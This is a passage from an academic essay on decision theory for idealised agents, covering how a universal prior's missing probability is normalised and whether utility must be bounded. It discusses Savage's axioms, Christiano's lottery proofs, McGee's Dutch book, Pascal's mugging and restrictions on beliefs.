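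The best argument for normalising is that it improves prediction. Lattimore and his co-authors consider sequences in which every even bit repeats the odd bit before it, while the odd bits can be anything. They prove that the normalised prior's probability for the correct even bit approaches 1, and that the same holds for any computable pattern that fixes some of the bits. The unnormalised prior's probability can fail to approach 1, because on some of these sequences its probabilities for the next bit repeatedly add up to substantially less than 1. This matters for classification, where inputs and labels alternate and only the labels need to follow a simple rule. Normalising also doesn't make prediction harder to compute. With or without it, an algorithm can produce estimates of the next percept's probability that converge, but cannot determine how close they are to the true value.

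Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, report that the 2011 convergence proof depends on a result cited as a private communication, for which they could find no public proof. They give their own proof for computable patterns and add convergence rates. At each position the pattern fixes, the error is the probability given to the wrong bit. The sum of the squared errors is finite, with a bound that grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern. The sum of the errors can grow without limit, though very slowly. They agree that normalising matters for such patterns, but suspect that only some universal priors fail without it.

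Better prediction doesn't determine which repair is right. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two environments. Environment A always outputs 1. Environment B outputs 0 with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise stops for good. The semimeasure assigns probability 0.5 to a first percept of 1 and 0.25 to a first percept of 0.

- Solomonoff's method rescales the average, so the probability of a first 1 is 2/3.
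- Rescaling each environment before averaging makes it 1/2.
- Keeping only histories that never end makes it 1, because B is certain to stop sooner or later.

Lattimore and his co-authors acknowledge that Solomonoff's normalisation isn't unique, but consider it the most attractive. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that there is a canonical choice. Leike and Hutter report that, for some universal priors, no algorithm can produce estimates that converge to the probabilities obtained by keeping only endless histories, though that option may look the most principled.

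### A perilous environment

Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment in which these choices change what the agent should do. The agent has two actions, 1 and 2, and the reward equals the number of the action. Action 1 is safe, but each time the agent takes action 2, the environment ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ.

Taking action 1 for ever is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. No probability is missing under this strategy, so its value doesn't depend on how we treat missing probability. If the agent takes action 2 for ever, the reward at step t arrives with probability 2⁻ᵗ. If death stops the rewards, this strategy is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent should choose action 1.

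For the Choquet integral, we need the worst continuation of each finite history. Under action 2 for ever, the history ends after exactly t percepts with probability 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾, for t = 0, 1, 2, …. By then the agent has collected 2 − 2 × 2⁻ᵗ. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation yields 1 at every later step, which adds 2⁻ᵗ. The total is 2 − 2⁻ᵗ, and its average is

Σₜ 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ × (2 − 2⁻ᵗ) = 2 − 2/3 = 4/3

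Under this reading, always taking action 2 beats every other strategy, including always taking action 1, which is the best strategy under the death reading. Normalising removes the peril altogether and gives action 2 its full reward at every step.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Action 1 for ever | Action 2 for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Death, counting only histories that never end | 1 | 0 |
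| Death, counting rewards received before the end | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 |
| Defect, normalised away | 1 | 2 |

The reversal between 2/3 and 4/3 has the same source as the suicidal behaviour. If we subtract 1 from both rewards, so that action 1 yields 0 and action 2 yields 1, the two strategies are worth 0 and 1/3 under the death reading, and their ranking flips. They are also worth 0 and 1/3 under the ignorance reading, but there each value has simply dropped by 1, so the ranking stays the same.

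The agent takes action 2 because it assumes that something follows every percept and that a reward of 1 is the worst that can follow, not because ignorance makes it willing to gamble on its survival. If the environment can end, that assumption is wrong, and no amount of pessimism about the continuations corrects it.

### What an algorithm can approximate

The ignorance reading has a computational advantage. Wyeth and Hutter show that an algorithm can approximate the Choquet value of the best strategy from below if it can do the same for the agent's beliefs and for a utility function that is continuous and never negative. As the algorithm runs more programs for longer, probability moves from shorter histories to their continuations. Extending a history never makes its worst continuation worse, so the estimate never falls. Under the death reading with negative rewards, a longer history can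 have lower utility than the shorter one it extends, so the estimate can fall, and in general no algorithm can approximate the value from below.

The practical gain is modest. Leike and Hutter had already shown that an algorithm can converge on an ε-optimal strategy when rewards are non-negative and counted up to the end. This is impossible for some universal priors under the older definition, which counts only endless histories. Wyeth and Hutter point out that such results require estimates to converge but not to rise, so their own theorem doesn't directly improve on them. They add that updating on evidence often destroys approximability from below, although a strategy that is optimal at the start stays optimal afterwards with probability one.

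### Whether ignorance justifies pessimism

Wyeth and Hutter concede that the ignorance reading does not itself justify assuming the worst. An agent could just as consistently assume the best continuation, and so value taking action 2 for ever at 2, or it could take some average of the best and the worst. They suggest that a philosophically justified normalisation might be the better answer.

Work on robust decision-making offers a partial defence of pessimism. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) study agents whose models assign each action a convex set of distributions over outcomes. At each step, nature may pick any distribution in the set, and its choice can depend on the agent's past behaviour. A robot, for instance, might have precise probabilities for how objects move but only a set of distributions for what people do. Such a model can be true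 without describing the world completely, so the agent can rely on a much weaker assumption than that one of its hypotheses is exactly right.

Appel and Kosoy define an agent's regret as its cumulative shortfall from the best worst-case reward achievable under the true model. For repeated tasks with finitely many states and actions, they prove that their algorithm keeps regret from growing faster than roughly the square root of the number of repetitions, though it isn't computationally efficient. An agent with low regret on every model does about as well on average as the best guarantee among the models that fit its environment, and may do better if nature isn't hostile. A later paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), claims an advantage over classical agents in the worst case, the criterion that a worst-case rule is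 designed for.

Someone might want a pessimistic agent because of these guarantees. But they don't show that a universal prior's missing probability justifies using one. In Appel and Kosoy's setting, the sets of distributions represent what the modeller thinks nature might do, whereas the missing probability comes from programs that stop producing output.

Appel and Kosoy also keep rewards between 0 and 1, and a worst-case rule does need a lower limit on utility. A universal prior includes environments that never produce a first percept, so some probability is missing right after the agent's first action. If continuations can be arbitrarily bad, this missing probability makes the Choquet value of every strategy minus infinity, or undefined if the possible gains are infinite as well.

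## The view that utility must be bounded

If every utility lies between −M and M, a strategy's average gain and average loss are each at most M, so its expected utility is finite. This is true under every probability distribution, provided the utility obtained is measurable. An agent with bounded utility never has to check whether its beliefs make an expectation infinite.

For any unbounded utility function, some probability distribution has no finite expected utility. If utility has no upper limit, then for each n = 1, 2, 3, … some outcome xₙ has a utility of at least 2ⁿ. Giving each xₙ probability 2⁻ⁿ makes a St Petersburg gamble, which has infinite expected utility. This works however slowly utility grows. Daniel Bernoulli suggested that the utility of money grows with its logarithm, which gives the original St Petersburg gamble a finite value, but prizes of e to the power 2ⁿ make the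 expected utility infinite.

So the bounded utility functions are exactly the ones whose expected value is finite under all beliefs. People disagree about whether a rational agent's expected utility must be finite under all beliefs, or only under those the agent might reasonably have.

### Boundedness from axioms of preference

Mathematical convenience is a weak reason to prefer one utility function to another. A better reason to prefer a bounded one would be that boundedness follows from principles a rational agent should accept anyway.

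The best-known principles are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Preferences between lotteries must be complete and transitive. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must not change their order (independence). If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery that gives either A or C, each with positive probability, must be worse than B, and another must be better than B (continuity). By their theorem, an agent that satisfies these axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that the theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes, for which unbounded utility is harmless. The axioms imply little about infinite lotteries. An agent could satisfy them while being indifferent between all outcomes, and between all finite lotteries, and still strictly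 prefer one particular infinite lottery.

Boundedness follows if the agent also ranks infinite lotteries by expected utility and applies the same axioms to them. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) gives a short proof. Let A be a St Petersburg lottery with infinite expected utility, and let B and C be ordinary prospects, with B better than C. Continuity requires some probability q above zero such that a mixture giving A with probability q and C otherwise is worse than B. But q times infinity is infinite for every q above zero, so the mixture is always better than B, which violates continuity.

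Savage's axioms cover acts with infinitely many consequences. As Pawitan and Lee explain, the first six axioms are enough to give events probabilities and to rank acts with finitely many consequences by expected utility. The seventh extends the ranking to all other acts. It requires that if an act f is at least as good as every consequence that g might have, then f is at least as good as g, and that the same holds with "bad" in place of "good". Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that the full set of axioms implies bounded utility.

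To construct the conflict, suppose utility has no upper limit. Divide the states of the world into events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, and let f be an act whose consequence on the nth event has a utility of at least 2ⁿ. Replace f's consequences after the first N events with a consequence of utility 0. The resulting act has finitely many consequences, so the axioms rank it by its expected utility, which is at least N. The original act f does at least as well in every state, so it is at least as good. This holds for every N, so f is better than any single consequence.

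Next, let f⁺ be f with a better consequence on the first event. By the sure-thing principle (Savage's second axiom, under which the ranking of two acts depends only on the states where they differ), f⁺ is better than f. But f is better than every consequence, including every consequence of f⁺, so by the seventh axiom f is at least as good as f⁺, which contradicts the first ranking.

Someone who wants to keep unbounded utility will first consider dropping the seventh axiom, which matters only for acts with infinitely many consequences. Savage considered it a stronger version of the sure-thing principle, and it's hard to see what is wrong with reasoning that way. Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs use a countable version of the sure-thing principle to rule out St Petersburg preferences. Without the seventh axiom, the agent needs another rule for acts with infinitely many consequences.

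### A lottery that is better than itself

In 2022 the computer scientist Paul Christiano published a proof that doesn't mention expectations at all. It compares lotteries directly, and doesn't assume that preferences are complete or transitive, or that they come from a utility function. It has three assumptions:

- No two lotteries are each better than the other, so in particular no lottery is better than itself.
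- There is a baseline outcome X₀ and a sequence X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈, …, each more than twice as good as the last. An even chance of X₁ or X₀ is better than X₀, an even chance of X₂ or X₀ is better than X₁, an even chance of X₄ or X₀ is better than X₂, and so on.
- If each of countably many lotteries B₀, B₁, B₂, … is better than its counterpart among A₀, A₁, A₂, …, then a mixture of the Bs is better than the mixture of the As with the same probabilities. This is a dominance principle for countable mixtures.

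Consider the lottery that gives X₀ with probability 1/2, X₁ with probability 1/4, and so on:

X∞ = ½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + ¹⁄₁₆X₄ + …

We can split the probability of X₀ into 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … and put one piece with each of the other outcomes. This gives the same lottery in a different form:

X∞ = ½(½X₀ + ½X₁) + ¼(½X₀ + ½X₂) + ⅛(½X₀ + ½X₄) + …

The two lines have the same weights, and the first bracket is better than X₀, the second is better than X₁, the third is better than X₂, and so on. If the utilities are 0, 1, 3, 9, …, for instance, the brackets have expected utilities 0.5, 1.5, 4.5, …, while X₀, X₁, X₂, … have utilities 0, 1, 3, …. By dominance, X∞ is better than itself.

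One way to try to avoid the conclusion that utility must be bounded is to treat all infinitely good lotteries as equal or incomparable, which means giving up dominance between them. The agent then no longer cares whether every possible outcome of such a lottery improves. Christiano's stronger versions of the argument show that giving up dominance between these lotteries still doesn't avoid the conclusion.

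Suppose there are extreme outcomes in both directions, and a lottery gives utilities 1, −3, 9, −27, … relative to X₀ with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …. We can pair the outcomes as (1, −3), (9, −27), …. The gain in each pair is twice as likely as the loss, so the pairs are worth −1/3, −3, −27, …, and all of them are worse than X₀. But we can also leave the 1 by itself and pair the rest as (−3, 9), (−27, 81), …. These pairs are worth 1, 9, 81, …, so every part of the lottery is better than X₀. This argument uses a much weaker dominance principle, which only compares a mixture with one fixed outcome. If every part of the mixture is better than X₀, so is the whole, and if every part is worse, so is the whole, which means that any ranking of this lottery against X₀ violates the principle.

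Indifference also leads to a contradiction. Suppose the utilities are 1, −2, 4, −8, … with the same probabilities. If we pair the outcomes starting with the first, each pair is exactly as good as X₀, so the whole lottery should be as well. If we instead set the 1 aside and pair the rest, each pair is again as good as X₀, but the 1/2 chance of utility 1 makes the whole lottery better than X₀.

Christiano later found a version that needs only extreme gains, and only the principle that a mixture gets no worse if we replace each part with something at least as good. He adds transitivity and the assumption that a chance of something better, with something worse otherwise, lies strictly between the two. Let each outcome be two-thirds as likely as the one before:

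Y = ⅓X₀ + ²⁄₉X₁ + ⁴⁄₂₇X₂ + ⁸⁄₈₁X₄ + …

Replace X₁ with X₀, then replace every even chance of X₂ or X₀ with X₁, every even chance of X₄ or X₀ with X₂, and so on. None of these changes is an improvement, and the result is

Z = ¹⁄₉X₀ + ⁸⁄₂₇X₁ + ¹⁶⁄₈₁X₂ + …

So Y is at least as good as Z. But Y is the same as a 3/4 chance of Z and a 1/4 chance of X₀, so it should be worse than Z.

Defenders of unbounded utility can reply that St Petersburg lotteries cause problems for almost every theory, and that dominance principles designed for finite cases may need a narrower scope. Perhaps the principles shouldn't apply to a lottery that is better than every one of its possible outcomes. That would deal with X∞, but it is less convincing for the alternating lottery, which is better than all its outcomes only if we arbitrarily decide that the gains outweigh the losses. Christiano first concluded that anyone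 committed to unbounded utility should probably stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty, though he later became somewhat more willing to give up dominance instead.

### McGee's bets

Vann McGee's "An Airtight Dutch Book" (1999) uses an infinite series of bets to argue that utility must be bounded. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. McGee's bets are on a fair coin that someone tosses until it lands tails, and the stakes are in units of utility. The amounts below come from Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*.

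| Bet | Tails on toss 1 | Tails on toss 2 | Tails on toss 3 | Tails on toss 4 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −4 | +12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | −12 | +32 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −32 | +80 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −80 | 1 |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Bet 5 also pays 192 if the first tails comes on toss 5, and the pattern continues. Every bet has an expected utility of 1, but an agent that accepts them all loses 1 however the coin lands.

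After n bets, the agent has a certain loss of 1, plus a 2⁻ⁿ chance of a prize of (n + 1) × 2ⁿ. Each new bet halves the chance of the prize but more than doubles its size, so accepting it raises expected utility. After infinitely many bets, the agent has no chance of a prize and is left with the loss. If utility is bounded, the prize's utility can't keep doubling, so the agent eventually turns down a bet, which ends the scheme.

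Lopez-Wild describes the failure in terms of limits. Whatever the coin does, the total payoff settles at −1 as the number of bets grows, but the expected total grows without limit. The dominated convergence theorem rules out this mismatch if a single bound applies to the total payoff after every number of bets. He concludes that infinitely many bets aren't a problem in themselves, as long as the expectations converge to the right value. McGee drew the stronger conclusion that an agent with unbounded utility who faces infinitely many bets has no rational plan of action.

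Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, reply that the mistake is in the step from "each bet is worth taking" to "take them all". Adding a bet improves any combination of the others, and leaving one bet out of the full set lowers the expected utility from −1 to −2. But the full set is worse than no bets, so an agent that chooses once and for all shouldn't take it. The inference works with finitely many options because some combination is best, and it must include every bet that improves all combinations. It fails with infinitely many when there is no best combination.

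Their example of Satan's apple shows that the same trouble can arise when utility is bounded. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden, and staying matters more to her than any amount of apple. Whatever other pieces she takes, she does better by taking one more, but if she takes them all, she has to leave. A bounded utility function can represent her preferences because there is only one apple and one Garden. She should take some large finite number of pieces.

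If Eve has to decide piece by piece, she may not manage that. Suppose she can't commit to a plan and is sure that her present choice won't affect later ones. Arntzenius and his co-authors accept that rationality then requires her to take every piece. In their view, she hasn't been irrational, and she suffers because she can't bind herself. Not everyone will agree, but the problem is the same whether utility is bounded or unbounded.

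*Trust in Bayes* (Yudkowsky, 2008) makes a similar point with delays. Someone whose utility can't exceed 1 can take 0.5 today or 0.75 tomorrow, and tomorrow can trade the 0.75 for 0.875 the day after, and so on. Each trade is an improvement, but an agent that always trades never collects anything. Neel Krishnaswami objected in the discussion of *Trust in Bayes* that bounded utility solves McGee's problem, because the expectation of the sum then equals the sum of the expectations.

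Both seem to be right, but about different failures. In McGee's series the payoffs converge for every sequence of tosses and the problem is only in the average, so a bound repairs it. The series of delays involves no uncertainty, so there is nothing to average. It fails because the utility of waiting for ever is not the limit of the utilities of waiting longer and longer, and a bound doesn't change that. McGee's bets therefore do count against unbounded utility, but they don't show that a bound makes infinite sequences of choices safe.

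### Loving life without limit

Yudkowsky's main objection to McGee is that "the utility function is not up for grabs". He says he loves life without limit or upper bound. If that is what he cares about, a theorem about infinite series of bets gives him no reason to care about something else. Arntzenius and his co-authors regard a compulsory bound as a last resort, because some preferences that look perfectly coherent need unbounded utilities to represent them.

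An agent with bounded utility can still always want more life. Suppose the utility of living t years is 1 − 2^(−t/1000), which always increases with t but never reaches 1. The bound limits how much probability the agent will give up for a longer life. With this function, a 50% chance of 20,000 years is better than a 49.99% chance of any lifespan, however long. Yudkowsky considers that kind of trade-off stupid, and a different bounded function would only move it to longer lifespans.

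With unbounded utility, by contrast, for any certain outcome and any small probability, some prize is large enough that the small chance of it is better than the certain outcome. Kosonen illustrates this with Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for money and promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. If the agent gives every such promise some probability, and the probability doesn't shrink as fast as the promises grow, the stranger can promise enough happy days to make paying the better choice. With bounded utility, a one-in-a-trillion chance of even the best outcome adds at most a trillionth of the difference between the best and worst utilities to the agent's expected utility. Kosonen notes that this only limits what the agent will pay, and that a very high bound gives little protection.

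Someone can sincerely say that their utility is unbounded and still walk away from the stranger. Their statement may then not describe how they choose. If it does, nobody can argue them out of it by pointing to McGee's bets, but they can't also keep Savage's seventh axiom or Christiano's dominance principles for every lottery.

### Which acts the axioms admit

Savage's axioms require the agent to rank every function from states to consequences, including acts like f and f⁺ that it may never face. Cassese considers this breadth a weakness of the theory. It also invites the charge of begging the question, because axioms that admit every act also admit St Petersburg acts, and utility must then be bounded.

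Christiano's proofs have a similar premise, since they assume preferences over all countable mixtures of outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require only that finite mixtures of available lotteries also be available. Given an unbounded utility function, the lotteries with finite expected utility meet this requirement. They include many lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes, but no St Petersburg lotteries. Richard Kennaway has revised Savage's axioms along these lines to allow unbounded utility.

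The simplest restriction, which allows only finitely many possible outcomes per decision, is harder to defend. Christiano gives the example of his parents choosing how to raise him. If he might face any of infinitely many decisions, their choice had infinitely many possible outcomes, even if each of his own decisions has only a few. Anyone defending a looser restriction has to explain why no reasonable agent could have St Petersburg beliefs, and de Blanc's theorem suggests that agents with a universal prior already have them. The axioms of preference can't settle this question because it is about beliefs.

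### Adding up value across people

Bounded utility also fits badly with the idea that the value of an outcome is the sum of its value for each person. Kosonen takes an example from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. One prospect gives a very large number of happy lives if a coin lands heads and one headache if it lands tails. Another gives vastly more happy lives on heads and two headaches on tails. If the utility of the smaller number of lives is already close to the upper bound, the extra lives add too little utility to make up for the extra headache.

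Her own argument uses the ex ante Pareto principle, which says that if a prospect is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall. Suppose outcomes are better the more total well-being they contain, and the number of people has no limit. For utility to be bounded, it must then level off as the total w grows, as in the function w/(1 + w). Alice, the only person affected, can have a well-being of 1 for certain or an even chance of 3 or 0. If the gamble is better for her because its average is 1.5, then by ex ante Pareto it is better overall. But if no one else exists, the gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, while the safe option's is 0.5. Someone who maximises bounded utility would therefore choose the safe option, which is worse for Alice and better for no one.

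The conflict returns when other people exist, even if Alice should be just as cautious about her own well-being and value it with the same function. Suppose the gamble now gives her 3 or 0.5. Its expected utility for her is about 0.54, so it is better for her than a certain 1. Suppose also that other people have a total well-being of 96 in the state where she would win, and 0 in the state where she would lose. Her gain raises the total from 97 to 99, which adds only 0.0002 to utility, while her loss still lowers it by 0.17. The safe option again has the higher expected utility, although the gamble is better for Alice and makes no difference to anyone else.

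These examples are a serious problem for anyone who wants both additive value and bounded utility. They don't apply to an agent whose utility isn't a function of total well-being. They also don't favour every alternative. Kosonen acknowledges that ignoring tiny probabilities, the approach she finds more promising, also violates ex ante Pareto, and she cites an argument by Zachary Goodsell that unbounded individual utilities lead to violations.

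### What a bound leaves open

The utility obtained can be unmeasurable even when utility is bounded. For example, "yes on V" has no expected utility, although its utility is always 0 or 1. Arntzenius and his co-authors give another example, based on a construction by Wacław Sierpiński that assumes the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis. Every point of a square dartboard is black or white, every vertical line is almost entirely black, and every horizontal line is almost entirely white. If the white region had an area, adding up the vertical lines would give an area of 0, while adding up the horizontal lines would give the area of the whole board. A bet that pays 1 if a random dart lands on white therefore has no expected utility.

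A bound doesn't guarantee a best option either. Suppose God lets someone choose any finite lifespan, and their utility is bounded but always increases with length of life. Whatever number they name, a larger one would have been better. The bound still helps in one way, because the possible utilities then have a least upper bound, and the person can get as close to it as they like by naming a large enough number. If their utility instead grows in proportion to lifespan, Arntzenius and his co-authors can only rank the options, with asking for two years better than asking for one.

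## The view that unbounded utility is acceptable if beliefs are restricted

A St Petersburg gamble has infinite expected utility because its prizes grow without limit and their probabilities fall too slowly to compensate. Bounding utility rules out such prizes. Someone who wants to keep utility unbounded can instead require the agent to assign lower probabilities to large prizes. For instance, if the agent gets utility n with probability 2⁻ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3, …, utility has no upper limit, but the expectation is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2.

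The mathematician Scott Garrabrant raised this option in reply to Christiano's proof that unbounded utility conflicts with dominance. He doesn't favor unbounded utilities, but he thinks most, perhaps all, of the problems people blame on them come from utility functions that aren't integrable under the agent's own beliefs. He sees nothing basically wrong with an unbounded utility function if extremely good and extremely bad events are unlikely enough.

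### Mixing and learning

Combining finitely many integrable distributions always gives another integrable one, because a weighted average of finitely many finite numbers is finite. If expected absolute utility is 3 under one distribution and 50 under another, and the agent gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, then expected absolute utility under the mixture is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 50 = 7.7. The restriction would be of little use if ordinary reasoning could take an agent from integrable beliefs to non-integrable ones.

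Updating is safe too, if the data D had a positive probability. Let 1_D be 1 if D occurs and 0 otherwise. Then

E[ |u| given D ] = E[ |u| × 1_D ] / P(D) ≤ E|u| / P(D)

The inequality holds because |u| is never negative, so leaving out cases outside D can't raise the total. Data with a prior probability of one in a million can multiply expected absolute utility by up to a million, but can't make a finite expectation infinite.

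Countable mixtures, however, can combine guaranteed outcomes, each with finite utility, into a St Petersburg gamble. Christiano's proof relies on such mixtures, but Garrabrant's agent does not need to rank them.

### One condition for all strategies

An agent that chooses among strategies needs more than one integrable distribution, because each strategy produces its own. A simple condition on the prior covers them all. First, treat every possible series of chance results as a separate environment, so that no environment involves chance. Then let B(ν) be a number that absolute utility can't exceed in environment ν, whatever the agent does. If utility is measurable under strategy π,

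E_π|u| ≤ Σ_ν w(ν) B(ν)

because the strategy obtains at most B(ν) in each environment (with uncountably many environments, the sum becomes an integral). The right-hand side doesn't mention the strategy. If it is finite, every strategy has a finite expected utility, and one limit applies to all of them.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose environment n has probability 2⁻ⁿ and gives utility 2ⁿ if the agent's first action is to name the number n, and 0 otherwise. An agent that names k is right with probability 2⁻ᵏ and gets utility 2ᵏ if it is, so every strategy has an expected utility of 1. But B(n) must be at least 2ⁿ, so the sum in the condition is infinite.

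If the prize is 3ⁿ instead, naming k has an expected utility of 1.5ᵏ, which is finite for every k but grows without bound. If an agent names k with probability ½ × (2/3)ᵏ, each k contributes 1/2 to its expected utility, so the total is infinite. The agent's own randomising has created a St Petersburg gamble. So if the agent may randomise, the expected absolute utilities of all its strategies need a common bound, and a finite expectation for each deterministic strategy isn't enough.

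### Staying in a loop

Suppose the agent can leave a loop at once, for a utility of 1, or stay until the loop ends. At each step the loop continues with probability 1/2, so it ends at step n with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If staying until the loop ends at step n has utility 1.5ⁿ, the expected utility of staying is 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = 3, and the agent should stay. With 1.9ⁿ the expected utility is 19, and with 1.99ⁿ it is 199. With 2ⁿ every term in the sum is 1, so the expected utility of staying is infinite.

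In general, staying has a finite expectation if the probability of continuing, multiplied by the growth in utility per step, is below 1. Ordinary uncertainty about that probability can make the expectation infinite, so the requirement that high utilities be unlikely enough is stricter than it sounds. With utility 1.5ⁿ, the expectation is infinite if the agent gives any positive chance to the loop continuing with a probability of 2/3 or more. If the agent considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the loop ends at step n with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), and even the expected number of steps is infinite, since it is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …. Watching one such loop end is enough to make the expected number of steps finite. But the expectation of 1.5ⁿ stays infinite however many loops the agent watches, because the agent never entirely rules out values above 2/3.

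Liu and Koenig (2005), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, study this problem for Markov decision processes, where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Their processes have finitely many states and actions, and utility is a non-decreasing function of the total undiscounted reward. In one example, the agent repeats an action until it reaches a goal, and each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2. Each attempt gives a reward of −1 under one strategy and −2 under the other. If utility is −2⁻ʳ, where r is the total reward, both strategies have an expected utility of minus infinity, although the first is better for any given number of attempts. If utility is simply r, the expected utilities are −2 and −4, so the strategies can be compared.

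Their main conditions for processes with gains, or with both gains and losses, are as follows, where a stationary strategy is one whose choice depends only on the current state.

| Rewards | Growth of utility | Condition | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative | At most linear | Every strategy has a finite expected total reward | Finite for every strategy |
| Never negative | At most exponential | Every strategy has a finite expectation for an exponential utility that grows at least as fast | Finite for every strategy |
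| Mixed | Bounded | Expected total gains or expected total losses are finite, under every strategy | Finite for stationary strategies |
| Mixed | At most linear | As for bounded utility | Defined for stationary strategies, possibly infinite |
| Mixed | At most exponential | Suitable exponential utilities of total gains and of total losses have finite expectations, under every strategy | Finite for stationary strategies |
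| Mixed | Any | Total gains or total losses have a fixed limit, under every strategy | Defined for every strategy, possibly infinite |

Whether utility grows linearly or exponentially matters because of how quickly the agent leaves loops. Under a stationary strategy, the probability that the agent is still among states it will eventually leave for good falls at least geometrically, while rewards accumulate at most linearly. Linear utility can't grow fast enough to offset that fall in probability, but exponential utility can.

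Liu and Koenig conjecture that most of the results for stationary strategies extend to all strategies. This matters because the best strategy for a non-linear utility function may not be stationary. They also show why even bounded utility needs a condition. Their definition takes the limit of expected utility over longer and longer horizons, but if rewards alternate between +1 and −1 for ever, the total alternates between 1 and 0 and there is no limit.

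### Axioms without the bound

Savage's axioms imply bounded utility, so anyone who accepts Garrabrant's position has to change them. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, attributes the boundedness to the requirement that the agent rank all acts. Toulet's *An Axiomatic Model of Unbounded Utility Functions* had relaxed the same requirement in 1986. Wakker's agent must rank every act with finitely many consequences. The ranking may include or omit other acts, but for each one it includes, it must also include enough cut-off versions of that act. A cut-off version replaces all consequences beyond some level with a consequence at that level.

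The first of Wakker's two additional requirements is that every included act is exactly as good as some act with finitely many consequences. This excludes St Petersburg acts, which are better than every such act. An act with finitely many consequences has some finite expected utility m, but cutting off a St Petersburg act at a high enough level leaves an act with expected utility greater than m, and the uncut act is at least as good as the cut-off one.

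The second requirement, truncation-continuity, is that if an act is better than some act with finitely many consequences, it must still be better after it is cut off at some high enough level. A matching rule applies to losses. For example, the loop with utility 1.5ⁿ has an expected utility of 3. An agent that valued it at 4 would prefer it to a sure 3.5, although every cut-off version is worth less than 3. Truncation-continuity forbids this, so extreme prizes add to an act's value exactly what they add to its expected utility.

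Wakker proves that under these conditions the agent maximises expected utility, utility may be unbounded, and every included act has a finite expectation. He gives up only one of Savage's postulates, completeness over all acts, which he considers the most questionable condition in decision theory. The theorem allows, for example, a normal distribution over utilities, which is impossible if utility is bounded.

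Richard Kennaway's *Utility need not be bounded* starts from acts with finitely many consequences and adds others as limits, much as mathematicians define integrals for simple functions first and then extend the definition. The sine function has no integral over the whole real line, but this doesn't mean that the real numbers must be bounded. Similarly, Kennaway's axioms allow unbounded utility but exclude the alternating St Petersburg gamble from the start. They do this without mentioning utility, which they are supposed to construct.

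He does allow the ordinary St Petersburg gamble, with infinite utility, and so has to give up the sure-thing principle. Suppose two acts differ only in that one pays more on the first toss. If both continue with the same St Petersburg prizes, both have infinite utility and the agent is indifferent. If both continue with nothing, the agent prefers the one that pays more. The ranking therefore depends on the part the acts share, which Savage's second axiom forbids. Wakker's version seems preferable for an agent that has to choose, because infinite utility gives it little basis for choosing a strategy.

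In Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's theory, unlike in Savage's, the agent can't construct gambles at will. As Kennaway explains, it has preferences only about how the world is, and the only gambles are those the world already contains. The averaging axiom requires that if A is better than B and the two are incompatible, "A or B" lies strictly between them. If A had infinite utility and B finite, "A or B" would also have infinite utility and be no worse than A, which would violate the axiom. Every prospect therefore has finite utility, although utilities may be unbounded. This is very close to Garrabrant's condition, and it follows from axioms about preference.

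### Beliefs that depend on what the agent wants

Under this restriction, an agent with utility 1.5ⁿ may believe that the loop continues with probability 1/2, but an agent with utility 2ⁿ may not, even if a fair coin that both can inspect decides whether it continues. This is awkward because beliefs are supposed to depend on evidence, and both agents have the same evidence.

A defender can reply that the restriction applies to the combination of beliefs and utilities, so the second agent can be right about the coin and still face a choice that expected utility theory doesn't cover. This reply is consistent and fits Wakker's theorem well, but it leaves the agent without advice about whether to stay. To get advice from expected utility theory, the defender needs a reason to think that enormous stakes are improbable.

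### Penalties on large stakes

One candidate is a leverage penalty, which gives very low prior probability to the agent's choice having enormous effects. If one decision determines the fates of N people, very few of them can be the one who makes it, so the agent might assign a probability of only about 1/N to being that person. Nate Soares, who also replied to Christiano, had a related suspicion. Before accepting that a huge number of happy people depend on his choice, he would want an explanation of how the universe came to be so large and how he came to be the one making that choice.

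A penalty of 1/N is not enough by itself, because the St Petersburg gamble has stakes of 2, 4, 8, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. The penalty must multiply a prior that already sums to one. If w is any such prior and each bound B(ν) is at least 1, we can replace each weight w(ν) with w(ν)/B(ν). Each environment then contributes at most w(ν) to the sum of weights times bounds, so the sum is at most 1. It remains finite when the agent rescales the new weights to sum to one.

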